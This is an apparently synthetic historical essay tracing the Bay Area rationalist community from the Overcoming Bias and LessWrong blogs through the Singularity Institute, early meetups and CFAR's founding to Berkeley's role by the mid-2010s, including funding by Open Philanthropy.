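# How the Bay Area rationalist community began, from Overcoming Bias to mid-2010s Berkeley

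## The blogs, the institute and the first meetings, 2006 to early 2009

The Bay Area rationalist community is a network of people around San Francisco who are interested in clear thinking and the future of artificial intelligence (AI), and who often share houses. It grew out of two blogs about errors of human judgment, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, and a small nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, whose founder wrote for both. "Rationalist" here means a member of this community, someone who tries to reason better, and has little to do with the philosophical school of Descartes and Leibniz. By the mid-2010s the community was centred in Berkeley and Oakland. In 2006 it hardly existed, and most of its future members knew one another only through blog comments, if at all.

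### Two blogs

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, started Overcoming Bias in November 2006. The title refers to cognitive biases, which are systematic mistakes in human thinking. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* lists 21 contributors from one of the earliest snapshots of the site, including the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, but Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, soon wrote most of it. In October 2008 the blogger nameandnature (2008) recommended it to friends as the blog of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and quoted its statement of purpose, according to which people who know the common patterns of error can work around them on their own or "build social structures for smarter groups". Hanson and Yudkowsky later disagreed about which approach should come first.

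Between 2006 and 2009, Yudkowsky wrote several hundred linked essays that became known as the Sequences. Their central lesson is that belief comes in degrees. A probability measures how sure a person is of a claim, and evidence should raise or lower it by a definite amount.

One error they cover is the conjunction fallacy, the habit of judging a story more likely the more detail it contains. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how probable it was that the United States would break off relations with the Soviet Union the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break, and the second group gave a higher probability. The detailed story can't be more likely, because the chance of two things both happening is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given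 the first. If a break has a 4% chance, and half of all such breaks would follow an invasion, the detailed story has a 2% chance. The remedy is to ask separately what evidence supports each detail and lower the estimate accordingly.

Yudkowsky used the conjunction fallacy again in a 2009 talk on giant risks, where a reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) thought it a ridiculous example because "plausible" does not mean "probable". That objection does not apply to the forecasters, whom Tversky and Kahneman had asked for probabilities. Much of the psychology then in fashion, especially priming studies, later failed to replicate, but the multiplication rule does not depend on it.

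By late 2008 Yudkowsky wanted a site where readers could write too. In January 2009 he announced a plan for a forum built on the code of Reddit, the link-sharing site. Readers would vote posts up or down, and editors would promote the best to Overcoming Bias. One reader asked how he would avoid "the downward drag of democracy", and another pointed out that hardly anyone except the two main authors was already submitting posts. A test version of LessWrong went up in February, and Yudkowsky's old posts were to follow as seed material. On 5 March he opened the site to other people's posts. Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

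For LessWrong's first two months, until the end of April, Yudkowsky forbade discussion of the singularity and human-level AI. *Topic that must not be named* records that users began joking about "The Institute that Must Not be Named".

### The institute

The Singularity Institute was older than either blog. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, to speed up the arrival of AI. He then came to think that a machine more capable than people could be a danger to all of them, and the institute turned to the problem of making such a machine safe. (The "singularity" is the hoped-for or dreaded moment when machines overtake their makers. Singularity University, which dates from 2008, was a separate venture, although according to *The Singularity Wars* the inventor Ray Kurzweil was active in both.)

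The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a critic of the institute, gives the clearest picture of how strongly it held its belief. In *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, he described the belief as the view that anyone who builds advanced AI without first having a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. Goertzel granted that there were risks, but after at least skimming everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, he had found no clear argument for the stronger claim. He also called an intense interest in rationalism a hallmark of the institute's circle. That interest is connected to the worry about AI, because if the case for worrying is long and strange, listeners need some training before they can judge it. Yudkowsky was saying more or less that by 2009.

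Early in 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley, according to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of its Wikipedia entry. It was tiny, and its fundraising campaign the previous year had raised $35,000 in three months. The move brought it closer to people who had money and liked technology, most importantly the investor Peter Thiel. Supporters later argued that Thiel would never have backed an institute in Atlanta, because donors like to meet the people they fund in person. That claim can't be tested, but the move does explain why one of the blog's two main authors and his colleagues were already in the Bay Area when its international readers began to want to meet.

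The institute held the Singularity Summit, a public conference on the future of AI and its risks, every year from 2006 to 2012, at first with Stanford University and with Thiel's money. The financial review *SIAI* puts the cost of the 2007 Summit at about $101,600, nearly three times what the 2004 campaign had raised.

### The first meetings

The earliest Bay Area dinner with a surviving invitation that gives numbers took place on Thursday 21 February 2008 at Classic Sichuan, a restaurant by the train station in Millbrae, south of San Francisco. Yudkowsky picked the day because Hanson would be in town, and he ate there beforehand to check the food. Fifteen people told him they would "definitely" come and another 27 said "maybe", but no head count has been found. The best evidence of attendance is a complaint from a reader that autumn, who recalled that three extroverts had dominated a round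 table of twelve at the last Bay Area meeting, in a crowded restaurant. If this was the Millbrae dinner, as seems likely, at least a dozen people came.

The next dinner followed the Singularity Summit in San Jose on 25 October 2008. Its organiser, Mike Howard, had not been within 5,000 miles of the city since Bill Clinton was president. He booked a table for 21, though this figure again predates the event. When someone asked whether the Summit's entrance fee applied, Howard answered that the dinner had nothing to do with the institute and was for aspiring rationalists, many of whom "just happen to be Singularitarians too". He plainly wanted to keep the two apart, although he had chosen the date to fit the institute's conference.

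Regular meetings began the next month, organised by a reader named Robin Gane-McCalla. The first was on Monday 17 November at TechShop in Menlo Park, in a room with seats instead of a restaurant, so that people could hear one another. Yudkowsky promised to try to stay in the background. For the second, on 10 December, Gane-McCalla planned to present ideas on how to define intelligence, and anyone could bring a paper or video to share. In *Bay Area Meetup Wed 12/10 @8pm*, Yudkowsky (2008) also asked readers to join a mailing group so that he wouldn't have to advertise every meeting on the blog. Neither announcement gives attendance figures.

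Readers also met in Boston that November, and one of the people planning the San Jose dinner had been to a meeting in Manhattan. Activity in the Bay Area was not yet centred on Berkeley. Millbrae, San Jose and Menlo Park all lie on the other side of the bay.

By the spring of 2009, people were staying late at the meetings. Anna Salamon, who later helped found the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), announced one for 5pm on Sunday 29 March. In *Bay area OB/LW meetup, today, Sunday, March 29, at 5pm*, Salamon (2009) promised that Yudkowsky, "many other exciting LW-ers" and the institute's new president, Michael Vassar, would be there, and that Gane-McCalla would run rationality games. How many people came is again unknown. Yudkowsky commented that he had got home at 4:08 in the morning and that the meeting had been "epic", and another guest resolved to arrange things so that they could stay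 to the end next time.

### Should rationalists form a group?

Hanson doubted that this enthusiasm was healthy. In early November 2008, shortly before the first evening at TechShop, he published *The Evil Pleasure*, which began with an article on religion by the anthropologist Pascal Boyer. Boyer argued that believers show their loyalty when they profess something outsiders find absurd, because the evidence gives them no other reason to say it. Hanson applied this idea to his own readers. People enjoy finding that they and their friends believe something most others do not, he wrote, and they enjoy letting others know it even more. He called the feeling evil and told readers to "take no pleasure when you and your associates disagree with others". A day or so later he added that what mattered was believing the same as an in-group, relative to an out-group, whatever the size of the group.

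The mechanism matters in a circle like this, whose members took seriously several ideas that outsiders found odd, such as freezing the dead for later revival and the danger from superhuman machines. If agreeing on such ideas is pleasant in itself, it rewards members for holding the beliefs they most need to check. In a comment at Econlib (2007), an economics site, one reader said they had already left Overcoming Bias over its "echo-chamber characteristics". Years before the blog existed, Hanson (2001), in *Rationality As Xenophobia And Showing Off*, had suggested that people may care so much about being rational because it makes them look clever, in which case a club for rationality would give them a good place to show off.

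Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, answered within days in Econlib's *In Defense of Rationalist Clubs*. Caplan wrote that Hanson's logic implied he should stop holding Overcoming Bias meetings, since the guests surely enjoyed their shared quest and looked down on people who did not share it. But Caplan thought the logic was wrong, because social pressure can work against bias as well as for it. At the George Mason economists' lunch table, anyone who makes a claim must bet on it or change their mind, and the others think less of a person who does neither. Caplan knew how badly a club devoted to reason could go, having watched the last stages of the Ayn Rand Institute's purge of the philosopher David Kelley in 1989, but he thought giving up clubs because of that possibility would be a drastic overreaction.

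Several commenters at Econlib thought Caplan had misread his colleague, and that Hanson objected to feeling superior, not to company. Hanson's conduct supports their reading, since he had met readers in Millbrae that February and kept attending such evenings afterwards. Another commenter, Jason Malloy, defended the pleasure itself as a basic ingredient of trust, but he also noted that heresy is easier for people with no important relationships to lose, which supports Hanson more than Caplan.

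Caplan's lunch table is a good example of a norm that punishes loose talk, but it is only one example, and Caplan was part of the group he described. A bet can also only test beliefs that events will soon settle. The Singularity Institute's most distinctive belief, that advanced AI would probably be catastrophic unless somebody solved the safety problem first, was about the least suited to a bet. Better evidence against an echo chamber is the long series of posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued, in the last weeks of 2008, over whether an AI could improve itself very fast. They later collected the posts as a book. This was the institute's own subject, and Hanson disagreed with its founder, his co-author, in front of all their readers.

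Yudkowsky worried about the opposite failure. "Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate", which he posted on 20 March 2009, is about atheists, libertarians, programmers, science fiction fans and others he called the nonconformist cluster. He argued that such people are stunningly bad at joint projects, partly because they voice every disagreement and keep their agreement to themselves. Anyone with a plan therefore hears only objections, even when most of the audience is in favour. According to the summaries in *The Craft and the Community*, the series the post belongs to, he kept pressing the point for a month. He argued that nonconformists demand too much before they will join anything, like fifty people splitting a sum of money who each demand 20% of it. Someone who wanted help for flood victims would do far better to ask the Pope to mobilise Catholics than to ask Richard Dawkins to mobilise atheists.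 He suggested that rationalists might deliberately do what churches do for their members, and organise around good causes.

Yudkowsky took the danger of a cult seriously, though he complained that critics applied the word to any group with an admired founder. The same series warns against communities that congratulate themselves and blame an unreasonable world, and against schools of thought that multiply because nobody can test them. His example was psychotherapy, where, without tests, people gained standing by founding new schools. Much later, some people interviewed for Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* said the Sequences contain the raw material for a cult. The article also describes Yudkowsky as consistently distant from community-building. That may be true of later years, but not of this period, when he tried out the restaurant in Millbrae and spent a spring writing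 about how rationalists should organise.

Hanson's next contribution, *Rational Me or We* (March 2009), was more constructive. LessWrong's users liked to compare rationality with a martial art. Hanson pointed out that most people stay safe by living in peaceful neighbourhoods and paying others to learn to fight. In the same way, they could rely on institutions for true beliefs, above all on prediction markets, where people trade on whether an event will happen and the price serves as a shared estimate of its probability. Each trader needs to know only one subject well. Yudkowsky replied that smarter bricks make for more interesting buildings, and that an institution had to be able to grow from a small group in an unfriendly world, because one that needed a million rational supporters would never get started. Another reader added that doctors who dislike a market's estimate will simply call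 the market flawed, unless they are already fairly rational. Yudkowsky had the better argument about what a few dozen people in California could do next, while Hanson was asking how anyone would know whether it had worked.

Data could have helped answer the question. If Hanson was right, people who came to meetings should have grown more alike in their opinions, and surer of them, without becoming more accurate than people who only read the blogs. Dated predictions from both groups would have shown whether this happened. Caplan's defence needed evidence that members actually bet and that the losers changed their minds. Yudkowsky had set himself the hardest test, since he wanted measures of skill that a teacher could run on a hundred students. In "Schools Proliferating Without Evidence" he had written that a craft succeeds or fails by such testing. Salamon made a start on 29 March when, minutes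 before announcing that evening's meeting, she asked LessWrong readers what a rationality questionnaire should contain.

On the same day, Yudkowsky posted an essay explaining that his own cause had stalled for years, until he gave up on winning supporters directly and set out to create rationalists instead. In July, before the results were in, the readers met again in Santa Clara, in what *Jul 12 Bay Area meetup* advertised as a larger house. The guests of honour were Hanson, Vassar and the Singularity Institute's summer interns.

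## Summer houses, weekly meetups and the founding of CFAR, 2008 to 2012

Most of the interns lived in the Santa Clara house where that July meeting took place, so the Singularity Institute's summer workforce was in effect hosting the blogs' readers. The next three years can be read the same way, with the institute looking for the staff and donors it needed in the houses, dinners and courses. They can also be read as people with unusual interests finding friends, which they would have done even without an institute nearby.

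### The summer house and the Visiting Fellows

The institute had also taken interns in 2008. In 2009 about 15 LessWrong readers came to work on projects to reduce existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently ruins its prospects. One of them, a software developer from Sweden, gave up five weeks of holiday to take part, and helped with the Singularity Summit's website and with The Uncertain Future, a program that calculates what a user's probabilities for various events imply.

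In the comments on *Jul 12 Bay Area meetup*, a regular guest told a shy newcomer that the interns were mostly college-aged. Someone who knew the house better replied that only four of the sixteen were 22 or under, and that most had done graduate study. After the meetup, one guest especially liked the people who had presented designs for human-level AI and theories about major diseases. Another, who had walked in and started introducing himself, asked for name tags, a host and a party game next time.

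From June 2009 the institute took such volunteers all year round and called them Visiting Fellows. They stayed from a week to several months, and the institute paid for their room, food and, if necessary, flights. Anna Salamon, who recruited them, told readers that several brilliant people had failed to apply because they feared they weren't good enough, and that people shouldn't let such shyness stop them when the world needed saving. Fellows wrote academic papers, worked on LessWrong's wiki and wrote posts for the site. One of them kept Yudkowsky company while he worked on a book about rationality, and helped him beat his record for words written in a day.

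### What the institute wanted

The institute's people explained their motives most clearly in February 2011, when Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, interviewed several of them, including Jasen Murray, who ran the Visiting Fellows programme. They listed "evangelism" among their main activities, by which they meant getting more people interested in their work and laying the groundwork for a team that could build friendly AI, a superhuman machine whose goals suit human beings. They told him that the Fellows programme had mostly been a way to bring interesting people into contact with the institute, and that it had almost paid for itself in donations.

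The programme cost about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 over a full year, which was more than a third of the roughly $500,000 that the institute spent. The institute had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel. These figures were estimates from a conversation, and nobody broke down the donations, which might have come from former fellows or from older supporters who liked the programme. Still, the institute counted donations as part of the return on hosting people, which made the programme a form of recruitment, and it was open about this.

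Karnofsky accepted that unfriendly AI was an existential risk but doubted that the institute's people were the ones to deal with it. He argued that if they had rare insight and rationality, they should be able to use it to produce something that many people try and few manage, such as patents, respected publications or commercial products. The effort would also hold them to a standard other than their own intuitions. They answered that they had often changed direction, as when Yudkowsky dropped a programming language he was designing, and that useful inventions might speed up dangerous AI. Karnofsky suggested fields he considered harmless, such as speech recognition and translation. On that point the institute's caution looks better in hindsight, because the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out of research on machine translation.

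Fifteen months later Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, argued that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than giving it. He wrote that an AI could work like Google Maps, which finds the best route and displays it, and he thought this would be safer than a machine that acts on its own conclusions. He complained that the institute had hardly considered the difference. He was also bothered by a theft of $118,803 in 2009, when the annual budget was $541,080.

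He had enjoyed the Sequences and disagreed with little in them, but he did not think they showed that their author was unusually rational, just as good essays about basketball do not show that their author can play. He also noticed that the institute's staff seemed to spend more time on LessWrong posts and rationality training than on AI. If the institute hoped that a more rational public would eventually support its mission, he thought it had even more reason to test whether its own people were unusually rational, and he saw no such tests.

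Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director since November 2011, had read a draft and thought the complaints were either correct or had never been clearly answered in writing. In the comments under Karnofsky's essay, he said the institute was going through "comprehensive changes". He later offered the Sequences, the Summit and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story as evidence of ability. Karnofsky had enjoyed all of them but did not think they were enough. Another reply was that LessWrong readers had done better than other groups on reasoning tests. But people who read about biases for pleasure should do well on tests of bias, and Karnofsky was asking what else they could do. Wealth and prestige are crude measures, since they depend on luck and on what a person is trying to achieve, but the institute, which was about to start selling courses, had no better measure to offer.

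### Forty people in a Starbucks

Lucas Sloan began organising LessWrong meetups in Berkeley in the summer of 2010. Seven people came to the first, and by March 2011 about 40 were coming. That was more than he had dreamed of, but he missed the smaller group. He wrote that nobody can have a good conversation with 40 people in four hours, so the crowd split into about ten groups of four, and people drifted between them as their interest shifted. Because everyone met only once a month and talked about high-minded subjects instead of the small things from which friendships grow, he was friendly with all of them but friends with only a few.

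His remedy was to meet more often, so that each gathering would be smaller. From 23 March he would be at the usual Starbucks in Berkeley every Wednesday at seven. Shannon Friedman and Divia Melwani would host Thursdays at a house called Tortuga in Mountain View, near the southern end of the bay. The "official" meetup, for newcomers, would still be held one Saturday a month. A reader worried that people would skip a weekly dinner with no topic, since there would always be another one the next week. Someone else asked for venues within an easy walk of a train station.

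Sloan had taken the idea from the New York group. *Meetups & Local Communities* (mingyuan, Ravid and Multicore, 2021) lists that group as the movement's oldest and dates it to 2009, although Bay Area readers had been eating together since early 2008. Hanson started the New York group by accident in April 2009, when he invited readers to an evening during a conference trip and about 15 came. Murray, who then lived in New York, promised to be at a fixed place twice a month for at least two hours, even if no one else came, which gave the others a reason to come.

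In April 2010 Murray left to run the Visiting Fellows programme. His successor, who wrote under the name Cosmos, moved the group to weekly meetings in a private home and temporarily banned discussion of AI. Members set themselves weekly goals and had to admit to the group when they missed them. They also sang karaoke, jumped off waterfalls and greeted one another with hugs. Almost all the group's growth came through friends of members. Cosmos described all this on LessWrong and mentioned that several members had left their partners and some had found new ones in the group. A reader replied "Cult alert". Yudkowsky answered that he was tired of hearing the word whenever rationalists tried to organise themselves as well as a model railway club.

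Sloan did not explain where his extra 33 people had come from. One likely source is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan fiction that Yudkowsky began publishing online in 2010. In it, Harry has a professor for an adoptive father and investigates magic by experiment. Yudkowsky started it partly because he was stuck on his rationality book and wanted writing to be fun again. It reached people who might never have read an essay on probability, and some of them ended up working for the institute. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) thanks a volunteer named Ethan Dickinson, who had discovered rationality through the story and was transcribing videos of the Summit.

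### From the minicamp to CFAR

The Fellows programme in its old form ended in March 2011, and courses took its place. The first was a "minicamp" in Berkeley from 28 May to 4 June, and the institute paid for board and lodging. Salamon, Muehlhauser and Melwani were the advertised instructors. The plan was for sixteen three-hour sessions: eight on rationality, five on social skills, including body language and clothes, and three on existential risk. There were 112 applications for 25 places.

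On the last day, participants answered questions about the week on a scale from 0 to 10. The median answer was 10 for whether they were glad they had come and 7.5 for whether their lives would go significantly differently because of it. Such answers are weak evidence. The organisers had noticed that ratings of their weekly practice sessions hardly varied with how much people seemed to enjoy them. A former Visiting Fellow recalled leaving that programme convinced that it had changed everything, then seeing most of the effects fade within months.

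Salamon had planned a better test, in which the participants and a group of rejected applicants filled in a long survey about income, happiness and friendships and would do so again a year later. She had considered choosing the participants by lot, which would have made the two groups alike on average, but the organisers decided to take the 25 people they most wanted. If the participants were doing better than the rejected applicants after a year, the course might have helped them, or the organisers might have picked people who were going to do well anyway.

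Salamon had also noted which applicants only just missed a place. If they did about as well as the participants, the course had probably added little, but if they did no better than the other rejected applicants, it would look more useful. With so few people, only a very large effect would be distinguishable from chance.

A ten-week "boot camp" for about ten people followed. *The first four days* (2011), by participant John Faben, describes its opening. In the "updating game", each player privately guessed the answer to an obscure question, such as the year a woman first orbited the Earth. The players then compared guesses and reasons, guessed again and looked up the answer. The game was meant to show them how it feels to change one's mind by the right amount. Faben found that he changed his guesses too little, but nobody kept proper records. He was happy to be living with ten bright people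 but doubted the lessons, particularly an exercise in asking strangers for things in order to be refused, for which he requested free ice cream in at least three shops. Salamon replied that the main purpose of the camp was to learn how to run such camps.

A popular exercise at the minicamp taught the value of information, a standard idea from decision theory. It is how much better a person can expect to do by choosing after learning something than by choosing before. Suppose a commuter is considering a new route to work. There is a 20% chance that it would save five minutes on every trip and an 80% chance that it would add ten. On average it would add seven minutes, so a commuter who had to choose once and for all should keep to the old route.

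But the commuter can try the new route once. If it is slower, they lose ten minutes and go back to the old one. If it is faster, they save five minutes on each of the next 400 trips, or 2,000 minutes. With a 20% chance that the route is faster, the commuter can expect to save 400 minutes on later trips and lose an average of seven on the trial itself. Even if the chance were only 1%, they could expect to save about 20 minutes and lose about ten. The instructors drilled people in asking how much something costs, how long it lasts and how often it happens, because the number of trips matters far more here than the exact probability.

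By the end of 2011 the institute wanted to hand this work to a new organisation. Its *Progress Report, December 2011* (2012) attributes this to the "branding confusion" of doing AI research and rationality education in one organisation, and predicts that the new organisation will bring significant funding to the reduction of existential risk. The report now carries the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the Singularity Institute adopted in 2013.

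Three more minicamps took place in May, June and July 2012, this time for a fee. Salamon's announcement, *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness*, opens with a former participant's promise of "superpowers", and several readers told her that it sounded like a self-help scam. One asked what evidence there was that a Christian retreat couldn't produce just as easily. She published the previous year's complaints. One participant reported that the social training worked at once, and strangers now smiled in the street. The lessons on reasoning had seemed right but were hard to turn into better decisions.

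The camps were a poor way to raise money directly. A three-day course cost $650 per person, of which about $460 covered four nights' food and lodging. With 25 participants, that left about $4,750, while pay for the five people who spent a month or more preparing the course came to about $15,000.

Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded the new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), in 2012, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*. CFAR's *Official Records* page gives the same year. According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, the founders drew up the legal papers on 18 July 2011 under the name Feynman Foundation, and changed the name on 10 July 2012. CFAR therefore became a working organisation in 2012, about a year after it was set up as a legal shell.

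The sources also differ slightly on when it became tax-exempt. Rice dates the exemption to July 2011, but a year later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2012) described it as recent. They may both be right, because American tax authorities commonly backdate an exemption to the day a charity was formed.

### A recruiting ground?

Volunteers ran the weekly dinners, which were not part of the spending that the institute described to Karnofsky. The institute paid for the houses and the 2011 courses. Some people were involved in both the meetups and the institute's programmes. Murray organised readers in New York before he looked after fellows in California, and Melwani went from hosting dinners in Mountain View to teaching at the minicamp within about ten weeks.

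Discussion at the minicamp was less one-sided than the recruiting theory suggests. Existential risk took up three of the sixteen planned sessions. One participant who watched for cheerleading found none, and thought many of the others were strongly sceptical about the risks. Another left with a much better opinion of the institute, which is consistent with the recruiting theory.

People's later careers are mixed evidence too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute told its supporters that Jesse Liptrap, a bioinformatician at the University of California, Berkeley, found the community through a meetup in the spring of 2009 and became one of the institute's larger donors and its treasurer. Of those who took the 2011 courses, one went to work on the computer game SimCity and another sold a company. Newsletters tend to feature guests who became donors, and nobody seems to have counted how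 many of the 40 people in Sloan's Starbucks ever gave the institute time or money.

Muehlhauser made the strongest claim for the recruiting theory in the Singularity Institute's newsletter in December 2012. He wrote that for twelve years "we've largely focused on movement-building", through the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes, to create a body of supporters and a pool of possible researchers. He had only arrived in April 2011, as an intern, and was raising money for a turn to research, so he had reason to present the past as a plan that had worked. But he gave much the same account in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), and it agrees with Yudkowsky's March 2009 essay on creating rationalists.

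The institute did plan to bring people into its own work, and that plan explains the houses and the free courses. But many people used what the institute had set up to meet one another. The plan does not explain why Sloan, who wanted friends, took part, or why a New York group flourished while refusing to discuss AI.

Muehlhauser now thought the institute had enough supporters to recruit its researchers from among them. That November, Yudkowsky and three others had spent a week working on a single mathematical problem at the institute's headquarters, by then in Berkeley. CFAR, also in Berkeley, continued to run the workshops.

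## What drew people to Berkeley and Oakland, 2012 to 2017

In 2009 a Bay Area rationalist could live almost anywhere around the bay, because meetings moved from town to town. By 2017 the community's main offices and many of its group houses (shared rentals whose residents were mostly members) were close together in Berkeley and in Oakland, just to the south. One explanation is that people came to work for the institute and CFAR, or to be near that work. Another is that they were drawn by effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, and by the money it brought. Or people may simply have moved to be near their friends.

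### From Santa Clara to Berkeley

The Singularity Institute moved north in stages. In *Where in the world is the SIAI house*, someone planning a trip for January 2011 asked for the address of the Visiting Fellows' house, having heard that it was moving from Santa Clara to Berkeley. Someone replied that the programme had only temporary quarters. By June the institute was renting two of the three floors of a new building on Shattuck Avenue in south Berkeley, and the monthly meetup was held there. In *Berkeley Monthly Meetup June 11th 7:00 PM*, the organiser asked guests not to disturb the neighbours on the middle floor.

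In 2012 the institute, soon renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began renting another Berkeley office, which MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) describes as busy every day. CFAR's earliest known premises were in MIRI's office on the outskirts of Berkeley, which was far too small for both organizations. At the end of June 2013 they moved to the third floor of 2030 Addison Street, half a block from the downtown train station and two blocks from the University of California. MIRI (2013) hoped to get to know the university's professors and students, and pointed out that Berkeley ranked first in the world in mathematical logic, the subject closest to its own research.

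Some meetup hosts moved too. Shannon Friedman had held her meetups in Mountain View at Tortuga, which *South Bay Less Wrong Meetup Saturday Feb 26th* describes as a planned community founded by Patri Friedman. By July 2012 she shared a house in Berkeley with several other people and was offering a spare room to women from the community who wanted to visit.

The organiser of a LessWrong group in Fort Collins, Colorado, accepted after a video interview and came for four days with a friend. They met Yudkowsky, Luke Muehlhauser, Julia Galef of CFAR and the mathematician who now ran the Berkeley meetup. The mathematician shared his groceries with them, and a local programmer gave up his studio so that one of them could sleep there. They also went to a housewarming at a San Francisco house nicknamed Asgard. A stranger could thus meet most of the leading figures in under a week if somebody like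 Friedman made the introductions.

It is much harder to say how many people moved permanently. In *The rationalist community's location problem* (2020), mingyuan, who had lived among its members, put the community at about 300 people. That round figure comes from some years later and does not show when each person arrived. The *Timeline of the rationality community* lists the growth of group houses as a subject still to be covered.

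### Work at the institute and CFAR

In September 2013 Galef wrote that CFAR's founders had picked the Bay Area simply because MIRI was already there. MIRI was CFAR's first fiscal sponsor, meaning that MIRI, an established charity, handled donations for the new one.

CFAR then gave people from elsewhere a reason to visit. It ran seven of its main workshops in 2013 and nine in 2014, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, and by July 2017 it counted 909 former participants. LessWrong's *The SF Bay Area* quotes a finding from CFAR's 2017 impact report that having "moved to the Bay Area due to CFAR" was among the strongest predictors that a participant's expected impact had increased. The finding shows that some participants moved because of CFAR, but it is weaker evidence that moving made them more useful, since someone who came for a job in AI safety would probably have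 scored well on such a measure wherever the job was.

The Bay Area drew people from as far away as Australia. Melbourne had a thriving group with its own charities, start-ups and shared houses, but Evan Gaensbauer (2018), in *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us*, reports that its core members moved to the Bay Area. They thought it obvious that they should be working to reduce existential risk, and they saw the Bay Area as the place to do it. They already had friends and group houses in Melbourne, so those alone don't explain the move.

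MIRI and CFAR had very few jobs, which is a difficulty for this explanation. In 2016 MIRI's director, Nate Soares, was hoping for a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year, up to twice what MIRI then had. Even that would have paid for only nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers, and some staff for operations, fundraising and security. CFAR was small as well. Most people in the community must have worked elsewhere, and Silicon Valley was an obvious place to find work. The two organisations probably attracted more people who wanted to be near their work than people they could employ.

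Lucas Sloan's readers' meetups in Berkeley began about half a year before the Fellows' house was moving, so the institute did not bring the meetups there either. The institute may have gone where its readers already met, or the university may have attracted both the institute and the readers. SPARC, CFAR's summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers, first met on the Berkeley campus in August 2012, and two of the five people who later ran it worked or studied there.

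Galef came to think that the region suited CFAR for reasons unrelated to MIRI. In 2013 she drew a map of the region's subcultures over the previous fifty years, with arrows from each group to the ideas it had spread or adopted. Computer scientists had taught people to treat decisions as problems of making the best use of limited resources. Start-up founders tried things quickly instead of planning endlessly, a habit she thought rationalists needed to learn. The 1960s counterculture had left behind meditation and a tolerance for unusual ways of living, so living on a boat or raising children with a group of friends surprised few people.

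One reader suspected that the map would give people "a burning urge to move to Bay Area". Another found it suspiciously full of groups that most people approve of, and a third wanted to see the same map for New York or Boston. That comparison would have been the real test, since Boston also has hackers, universities and start-ups. The local culture may well have helped people settle in, but by Galef's account it was not why CFAR chose the region, and it was as strong in San Francisco as in Berkeley.

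### Effective altruism moves west

The institute sought out effective altruists before they came to the Bay Area. In *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* (July 2012), Muehlhauser reported that his colleague Carl Shulman had spent dozens of hours building relationships with the "optimal philanthropy" community, an early name for much the same people. GiveWell, Holden Karnofsky's charity evaluator, completed its move from New York to San Francisco in February 2013.

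The first Effective Altruism Summit took place in the Bay Area the same year, and in 2015 the movement's main conference, by then called EA Global, met at Google's headquarters in Mountain View. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, these conferences took on some of the character of the Singularity Summit, which the institute had sold in 2012. Amy Willey Labenz, who had produced the Singularity Summit, later organised EA Global in some years.

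80,000 Hours, a British nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, followed more slowly. It told its supporters in May 2016 that it would move to the Bay Area. It planned to finish the move that October, the completion date given on LessWrong, but the last of the staff did not have visas until April 2017. Two years later the organisation went back to Britain.

People who see effective altruism as the main cause can point to grants from the Open Philanthropy Project, which grew out of GiveWell. Most of the money it gives away comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Between May and August 2016, it made three grants to the community's organisations, totalling $1,839,000. It wanted more talented people to work on the dangers of AI, and many of them would do so in Berkeley.

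### What the grants paid for

The smallest grant, in May, was $304,000 over two years for SPARC. The programme had cost about $90,000 in 2015, and nearly all its organisers were volunteers. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* that it hoped some of the most mathematically gifted teenagers in the country would learn about effective altruism and the risks of advanced AI. It also wanted to free the organisers from booking rooms and arranging travel. Several of them had other work it considered important.

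Open Philanthropy gave CFAR $1,035,000 in July, mainly because CFAR's workshops introduced people to effective altruism and could lead them into work on AI risk. The physicist Max Tegmark had suggested that the workshops played a significant part in the founding of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with such risks. MIRI had also found new researchers through a three-week summer course that CFAR ran for it in 2015. However, Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* judges CFAR's management to be "below the standards that we normally expect from our grantees". Open Philanthropy hoped the money would help CFAR become better run, and asked it to publish figures on how many participants had changed their plans because of CFAR.

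CFAR planned to spend $627,500 of the grant in the first year and $407,500 in the second, an average of $517,500 a year. This was a lot of money for CFAR, whose previous winter fundraiser had gone badly and left it with very small reserves. The yearly average was about two-thirds of the $759,829 CFAR raised in its much more successful appeal at the end of 2017. Open Philanthropy thought no one else was likely to pay for the improvements on this scale.

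In December 2016 Anna Salamon announced that CFAR would concentrate on AI safety. Open Philanthropy's grant probably supported a direction that CFAR already favoured, rather than prompting the change. CFAR had run MIRI's summer course a year before the grant, and its founders had worked with MIRI from the start.

Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $500,000 in August, after a much closer examination. It reviewed five recent results from MIRI's main line of research, a mathematical study of how a highly reliable reasoning machine would have to work. Its four technical advisers included Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, who later helped found the AI company Anthropic. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed some of the papers, and one Open Philanthropy staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the research mattered.

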